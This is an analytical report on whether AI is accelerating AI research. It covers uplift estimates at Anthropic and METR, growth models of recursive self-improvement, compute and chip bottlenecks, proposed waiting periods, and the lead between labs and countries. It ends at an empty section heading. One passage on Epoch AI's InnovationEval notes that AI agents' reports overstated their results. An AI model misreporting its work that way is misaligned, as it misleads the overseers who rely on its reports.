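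METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. By October, staff reported in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions, presumably without much thought, and METR gave the result little weight.

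It is also unclear what respondents mean by a number such as 4x or 12x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding interpretation of 4x, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do all their work, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. Redwood Research considered a speed-up that large very unlikely. An employee who has just watched AI finish a day's programming in an hour might easily report a higher number without considering the rest of the week.

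METR's latest experiment, a pilot published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared participants' results rather than asking for their impressions. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to get the most speed out of the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to match the result Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

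Because everyone used AI, the design also avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without it. But the 1.8x figure compares two models, so it leaves out any speedup from Opus 4.6 itself. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast on this task. A script's running time is also very easy to measure, so the gain is probably larger than it would be for choosing a research question.

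### Why eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Kwa tried to work out how much research the extra code represents.

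Kwa started with a standard economic formula in which research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and discussing results. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

researcher uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. Eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

This formula depends on an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Researchers might run many quick experiments instead of thinking carefully about which one to run, or every experiment might need a fixed amount of thought. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an adjustable "elasticity of substitution", which is higher when code can more easily replace other work. For each value, Kwa calculated how much coding must have sped up to produce eight times as much code.

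| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires enormously faster coding, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When it can, researchers code nearly all day, so each hour of coding needs to be only four or five times as productive. The results agree so closely partly by luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code grows by a factor of about 7.4.

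The calculation also rules out other work as a strict bottleneck. Suppose every experiment needed a fixed amount of thought. Even if coding were instant, people who used to spend half their time coding could only double the time they spent on other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much, so either they have changed how they do research or a lot of the code has little value.

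Kwa adjusted for the second possibility, that AI writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, AI made developers' contributions between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to around 2x once Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code. However, Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, so longer code probably explains little of it.

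Researchers may also write code of little value, perhaps partly because programming with AI is fun. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long AI runs and redoing a whole project's statistics for a single check. Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and including AI's help with other work would raise it. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and all the results depend on the guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding.

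### From faster researchers to faster progress

Research also needs computing power, so making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Kwa used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83x makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5x. This helps explain how Anthropic could report a speed-up well below 2x while its employees reported 4x.

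Applying the same formula in reverse to the 1.7x speed-up from AI at Anthropic gives an uplift of 2.6x, close to Kwa's central estimate for coding alone. Cotra, however, estimates about 10x.

Much of the difference comes from how Cotra treats training computation. Models improve because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find better algorithms, but only progress in algorithms speeds up when researchers work faster. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. If training computation still contributes 1, algorithms must improve three times as fast, contributing 3, for the total to double from 2 to 4.

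Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at 2–3x, to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's share of it. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the uplift has to be the square of this figure, or 4–9x. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more help over time. She suggests it might now take about 10x.

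Cotra is right that we can't simply apply Greenblatt's formula to the total rate of progress, because training computation has not sped up. But squaring the speed-up in algorithms magnifies any error in it. If the speed-up were 1.5x instead of 3x, the uplift would be 2.25x instead of 9x. She notes that 10x roughly agrees with the 12x from the Slack polls, but those polls are too unreliable to add much support. On Kwa's simple formula, an uplift of 10x from coding alone would require a hundred times as much code. If 10x is correct, AI must also be helping a great deal with other parts of research.

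### Testing AI researchers directly

Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a better training method, which is one of the most valuable parts of AI research. Owen and Lynette Bye described the test, InnovationEval, in October 2026. They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked AI agents that had never seen the method to find something that improved results as much.

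The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing power for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a model's score from 50 to 70, the agents would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. The agents' reports also made their results look better than they were, which would be a serious problem for a company relying on them without human checks. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

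One method is a small sample. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, whereas most human attempts to improve training fail. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same question and budget without telling them the answer. Some of them would probably also achieve much less than the published method.

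Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and gave each to a leading AI agent with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help.

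The original authors were unusually well qualified to spot mistakes because they had spent months on the same question. An ordinary conference reviewer has a few hours and might not notice that a finding is wrong or useless. But the authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already settled on their own way of answering the question, either of which could have made them harsher. Two rejections are too few to show how often agents would fail, but the contrast between successful engineering and unsuccessful research is still informative. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, argues that benchmarks miss this contrast because they test narrow tasks with easily verified results.

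### How AI can help so much and still fail alone

AI can make researchers much faster without being able to complete a project by itself. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, with 80 spent on coding, running experiments and writing up, and 20 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the project takes 28 days. That makes the researcher about 3.6 times as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula is enough to double the pace of research. But the same AI working alone would also have to choose the question and interpret the results, and the project could easily fail.

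METR's assessment of Anthropic describes much the same situation. AI was probably causing most of the acceleration, but it could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers reported only "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

In the 100-day example, the researcher could never become more than five times as fast, because the 20 days of judgement would remain. Real researchers can partly avoid this limit by changing how they work. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Testing several ideas instead of deciding in advance which is best saves some of the time that judgement would take, as long as the experiments need little time and compute and the results are easy to interpret.

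The results also differ partly because they concern different models. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, and the 15% and 2% results came from publicly available models. By October, Anthropic's researchers were using stronger internal ones. AI's judgement is improving too. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations for METR, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though METR's staff still found none of the designs useful.

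## Whether the speed-up will compound or slow down

If METR is right, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The pace could keep rising, since better models can do more of the research that produces the next ones. It could also fall back, since every discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Economists have a simple growth model for comparing these two effects, and people who disagree about an intelligence explosion mostly use some version of it.

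### The growth model

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computation to train an equally good model. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 for training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model, or about 2.5-fold a year.

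In the simplest version of the model, the growth of A depends on research labour, L, and on how far A has already come:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to labour. Doubling L multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and a company keeps the same staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. Companies have so far avoided this decline by hiring.

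If AI supplies the labour, L can grow without hiring, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers or better ones. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as A grows if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, raising it by about 7%. With λ at 0.35, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.15), lowering it by about 10%.

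These small changes add up if the doublings come quickly. Suppose A used to double every eight months, and handing the research over to AI makes A grow five times as fast at first.

| Case | Doublings of A after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 1.5 | 3 |
| λ = 0.35, growth fades | 5.5 | 9 |
| λ = 0.6, growth accelerates | 10.6 | Infinite after 23 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the 23 months are up. The fading case is more surprising, because the company still gets nearly four years' worth of progress in the first year. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has built several of the models in this debate, likewise expects automated research to make progress much faster even if the pace never accelerates afterwards (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A system that starts close to human level could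 therefore pass it without an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of the returns

What matters is the ratio λ/β, usually called r, which has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Researchers can estimate it from the period when people did nearly all the work. If A grew at a steady rate while companies hired, the extra labour must have just offset the harder ideas, so

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

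The two cases above have r values of 1.2 and 0.7. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92 to 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this value with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

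| Estimate | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1, so this is weak evidence for acceleration. Tadepalli finds that the largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving, on which published figures differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty with data they already have.

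An r above 1 is enough only if L grows in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues examine this link using the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They take r to be about 1, so those 4.5 points would have to double total research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

The actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out when AI coding help was of doubtful value. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

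Even 9% is probably too high as an average, because employees tend to overstate their uplift and research also needs chips. But each new point was becoming more useful during the period the average covers. Cunningham and colleagues, who published before METR's report on Anthropic, don't rule out that the figure will pass 15% soon.

METR's report changed Davidson's mind mainly about this link, because AI had added far more research labour than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index. If AI didn't cause the speed-up, then unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up a lot, a given amount of research must produce more progress than people thought, which also makes the loop stronger. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could still go either way".

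### Cotra's derivation

Cotra's estimate that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast relies on the same kind of model. She squares a 2–3x speed-up in algorithms to get an uplift of 4–9x. This assumes that progress depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, and is therefore proportional to the square root of labour.

The step from there to 10x comes from β. Suppose total research effort has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace, and hiring and new chips supply that doubling. Sustaining twice the old pace requires effort to quadruple every year, so AI has to supply the other factor of two. Because effort rises only with the square root of labour, the uplift must grow fourfold in a year, or twofold in six months. An uplift of 4x would have to reach 8x after six months just to keep progress from slowing.

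The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour has a share of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast is 2^(1/0.3), or about 10x.

| Labour share | Uplift if algorithms improve 2x as fast | Uplift if 3x as fast | Speed-up from a further tenfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 39x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 9x | 3.2x |
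| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x | 5x |

If labour's share is 0.3, the uplift researchers already get from AI would be 10–39x, before allowing for used-up ideas. Even the 12x from Anthropic's informal staff polls is near the bottom of that range, so either labour's share is larger or algorithms have sped up less than Cotra thinks. A low share would make the current uplift look enormous, but it would also make further uplift less valuable and an intelligence explosion look less likely.

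Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues report that Davidson's toy model also gives about a year if the software loop can sustain itself. Both results assume these conditions, so neither is evidence that the speed-up will compound.

### Compute for experiments

The labour share would fall if, as Erdil expects, chips become the scarce input once AI multiplies the amount of thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024.

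Their baseline model implies that labour can easily replace computing power. Their alternative model, which allows for frontier experiments getting larger over time, implies that labour can hardly replace it at all. The data were too limited to show which model is right. A lot therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Many researchers doubt that AI systems can keep speeding up AI research. Most of those interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress, and one said there was already a backlog of tasks waiting for chips. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

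Davidson replies that progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme version of this limit. He finds it more plausible that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

The past growth in AI chips is also hard to reconcile with a strict limit. The world's stock of these chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or more than a hundredfold in four years. If extra researchers would have been useful four years ago, and experiments had stayed the same size, today's chips could support a hundred times as much research. A strict limit is plausible only if experiments have grown almost as fast as the stock of chips.

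The recent speed-up may also be hard to repeat because the share of compute going to coding agents can't keep growing as fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Once a share exceeds 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again. Further growth in AI labour must then come from more efficient models, new chips, or chips taken from experiments.

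### Training time and scale

A better algorithm produces better AI researchers only after a company has trained a model with it, and a large training run can take months. But companies can choose shorter runs as algorithms improve. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally good model in nine days instead of 90. Companies can also train an existing model further instead of starting again. Training time therefore delays each improvement but doesn't limit how far progress can go.

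A more serious problem is that some algorithms help only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example using mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model is active at a time. This design might make a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training compute stops growing, a company never gets the larger benefit.

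Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only a factor of 2.6 over those eleven years. If research could achieve only that much without larger training runs, r would be about 0.1, and growth would fade almost at once.

Gundlach's result may overstate the problem, because researchers who expected ever larger training runs had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs. If training compute were fixed, they would look for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility, but nobody knows how much improvement researchers would find.

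Davidson also replies that companies probably measure algorithmic progress from one leading model to the next, and that training compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his example, a new model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. With the older model's 10²⁵ operations, the gain might be 2.5-fold. He concludes that the effect on r is small.

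But these numbers would reduce r by about a quarter, because the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3. An r of 1.2 would become 0.9, and growth would fade instead of accelerating. Even a modest correction matters when r is so close to 1, but Davidson made up the numbers as an illustration, so they aren't evidence that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. He asks companies to publish measurements to replace them.

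### Data

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a criticism by Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat on, and producing the data to train for them. On this view, an AI that is very good at improving a score still depends on people to decide what the score should measure.

Patel replies that AI research already has good measures of general progress. Researchers can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also test whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

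Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Finding such methods is ordinary machine-learning work, so an AI that can do machine-learning research should be able to do it too.

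Their result is a good answer for pretraining, but filtering can't recover knowledge that nobody has written down. Cunningham and colleagues also suspect that filtering gives a one-time boost, although AI may be able to keep designing new tasks for reinforcement learning. They point out that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Those could accelerate while a lack of data holds back ability in law or management. A Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive well before a TED-AI.

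Patel expects gains in one area to spread to others, because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images and much else. Patel imagines automated research making as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3, which supports the view that gains spread, but Patel adds that it still can't do a video editor's job. Another jump of the same size might bring that ability, or might mostly improve what AI already does well.

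### Tasks that people still have to do

In the example of the 100-day project, 20 days of human judgement limited the speed-up to five times. Tadepalli uses a more flexible model, in which researchers can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated work. With unlimited computing power, the most research that the same staff can do, compared with people working alone, is

(share of tasks only people can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

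Here σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can make up for another. At zero, the ceiling is five times, as before. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which gives a ceiling of about 60 times when people do 20% of the tasks and about six times when they do half.

The limit on the speed-up rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates how fast it rises from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, by this estimate. Acceleration can continue only if this process's own ratio is above 1, and Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45. Tasks that still need humans therefore seem less likely than slow gains in efficiency to stop an explosion.

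Both conditions have to hold at once, because an AI that can do more kinds of tasks without becoming cheaper to run only spreads the same chips over more work. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and the possibility that AI will choose research directions better than any human.

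The estimate for human tasks is probably too favourable, because it assumes that AI masters tasks in order of length. An expert may need only ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is real, while a model that can program for a week may still fail at it. Even so, the human share of the work seems to be shrinking. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

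AI might also run out of improvements in the parts of research it does best. Suppose training has two equally expensive components and AI can improve only one. Even if it cut that component's cost to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. A doubling of progress at Anthropic could be the start of an explosion or only a growth spurt, and the two would look much the same in the first year.

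### Chip supply

Even if software improvements can't sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, more and better chips might. AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more chips, and AI can help design better ones and automate the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives software about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives improvements in chip technology about a 65% chance and growth in chip production about 80%.

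*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how these loops reinforce one another. Many loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

But they are much slower than software, because they depend on construction, which local opposition can stop. At least 20 US data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chip production makes eventual acceleration more likely, but does little to support a forecast of superintelligence in 2027.

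### Deliberate delays

Companies or governments could also slow the loop on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

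The delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Existing models keep helping to improve algorithms, so the training run can start with better algorithms than it would have had six weeks earlier. If progress depends more on large training runs than the AI Futures Model assumes, the delay would matter more.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60–90 days for the industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) extends Lifland's estimates to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model.

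| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

During the wait, researchers keep using the best model available. If the help they get from AI doubles every five months, a model that is 60 days behind provides about three-quarters as much help as the newest one. When progress is faster, 60 days is a bigger gap, so the delay grows at later milestones.

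Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months. Both sets of estimates come from the model that did not predict the speed-up at Anthropic, so the exact number of days is not very reliable.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and is more hopeful about limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research. If experiments are the main bottleneck, such a limit would slow progress however good the models became.

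## Whether one system would lead or several would arrive together

If a laboratory has an AI better than every human researcher by 2028, its closest rival could be two years or two weeks behind. A forecast of the date doesn't predict the size of that gap. Even with a two-week lead, one system would have passed humans early, but it would be far ahead of all other AI only if rivals couldn't catch up quickly. At the end of 2026, the leading developers are only months apart.

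### The United States and China

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China's gap with the U.S. had shrunk to weeks.

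The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 only 1.2–1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The gap was 4.4–5.3 months on the ECI, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. In research-level mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

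All of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's two best models score 161 and 155, a backward-looking measure puts a follower at 155 only as far behind as the age of the weaker model, however long the follower will need to reach 161. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was in roughly this position, scoring about 155.5 against an estimated 161 for Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

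By August the backward-looking gap on the ECI was about four months. That would mean a Chinese model had already matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, but none seems to have done so. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of Chinese models. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot ran its tests at maximum effort, which typically took many more tokens than Fable or Sol needs for similar tests. He put the overall gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

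The gap was still months long in December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched an American one within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The leading American laboratories

The gaps between the top American companies are smaller still, and the leader keeps changing. Within 23 days at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 154, 150 and 152 on the ECI, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 4-point spread equaled less than four months of progress.

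One company could still pull away. In the summer, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's by 14. At rates of 25 and 14 points, two companies that started level would be 11 points apart after a year, which is about nine months of the slower company's progress. So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has pulled away. GPT-6 Astra overtook Claude Fable 5.1 in the autumn, and by November the two companies' newest models were about level again.

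### Models that the public can't use

Most of these comparisons use release dates, which can come well after a company starts using a model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Measured from that date, the projected wait for a Chinese equivalent is 10 months instead of 8.6.

In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, named safety, regulation and competitive advantage as reasons for a company to keep its best model to itself. He expected that in a rapid takeoff, Anthropic's internal model would be six months ahead of anything outsiders could use.

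Rules that delay a model's release but let its developer keep using it could widen this gap. Dwarkesh Patel worried about a six-month waiting period in 2030, during which a company's AI keeps improving itself while everyone else has models that lag by what would be years of progress at today's pace. The waiting periods Amodei proposed are different because they would restrict the company's use of a new model in its own research.

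Nobody outside the AI companies knows how far ahead the leader's unreleased models are now. The unreleased OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was stronger than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's rivals may have had equally strong unreleased models.

### How a four-month lead could grow

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in ability that a lead of a given number of months represents. If AI improves at five times the normal pace, a four-month lead equals 20 months of progress at the normal pace, even if the follower speeds up just as much and stays four months behind.

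| Pace of the leader and follower | Lead, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| Both normal | 4 |
| Both twice the normal pace | 8 |
| Both five times the normal pace | 20 |
| Leader at five times the pace for six months, follower at the normal pace | 28 |

In the last row, the leader starts four months ahead and makes 30 months of progress while the follower makes six. At 14 points a year on the ECI, 20 months of progress is about 23 points, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Few people would choose the older model for serious work today.

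A one-month lead may already mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, four months would amount to fewer than 5 points. The difference fits Mowshowitz's remark that "the months are denser now," but the comparison is rough because companies release models at irregular intervals.

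Progress may not reach five times the normal pace. If it does, the leader will also have more to lose from theft, because a rival that steals its newest model four months into the acceleration gains 20 months of ordinary progress at once.

### Computing power and chip controls

Dylan Patel argues that computing power is concentrating in two companies. OpenAI began 2026 with chips drawing about 2 gigawatts of electricity, and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. Together they were taking about 30% of the computing power added worldwide in 2026, and he forecast 40–50% for 2027 and possibly 70–80% for 2028. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the two companies' share of usable computing power would grow even faster.

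They can take so much computing power because they earn more from it than anyone else. A megawatt cost about $10–15 million, and Anthropic had made as much as $50 million in revenue from one. A company with margins like that can outbid almost every other customer, spend the profit on training, and use the better model to earn even more.

This process would produce two leaders unless one also outgrew the other. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both rates lasted for three years, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow about 2.4-fold. Such rates rarely last, and part of the difference comes from Anthropic's low starting point of $433 million in 2023.

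Dylan Patel himself called the 2028 figure very aggressive. To buy that much, the companies might have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell. Governments could block data centres or stop the two companies from releasing their best models, which would reduce the revenue that lets them outbid others. Suppliers also don't want to depend on two customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says Nvidia's chief executive is funding smaller cloud companies to create a "multipolar world."

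China has a much smaller share. Dylan Patel estimates that it added 30–35% of the world's new computing power in 2022 and now adds less than 10%. He attributes the fall partly to American export controls on chips and partly to Chinese investors, who are less willing to fund start-ups. He expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts in 2028, out of more than 200 worldwide. It might add another 50 in 2029, but with domestic chips that capacity would do about as much computing as 20 gigawatts of American chips.

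The date of the first superhuman system therefore affects the size of its lead. If the system arrives in 2027 or 2028, a single American company could have more computing power than all of China. If it takes until the mid-2030s, Chinese factories may have caught up.

So far the shortage of chips has delayed Chinese laboratories by only months. SemiAnalysis had written that they had too little computing power to reach the frontier. The Decoder points out that Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 days later. Kimi K3 did not reach the frontier, so SemiAnalysis wasn't wrong, but Moonshot got close with probably less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing power.

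Dylan Patel's explanation is that training one model takes a small part of a leading company's computing power. Anthropic pretrained Mythos with less than 200 megawatts over about two months. Most leading Chinese laboratories have 100–200 megawatts in total, so they can barely manage one such run. But American companies have been using around half of their computing power for experiments, an amount Chinese laboratories can't match. If AI agents take over the experiments, a company's chips will also determine how many researchers it has, so the Chinese laboratories' shortage of chips should matter much more than it does today.

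Learning from deployment could also favour the leader. If models eventually learn on the job, the company with the most customers will collect the most experience, and every copy of its model could benefit. This would give the company a reason to release its model rather than keep it secret, because a model used only inside the laboratory can't learn from customers.

### How rivals catch up

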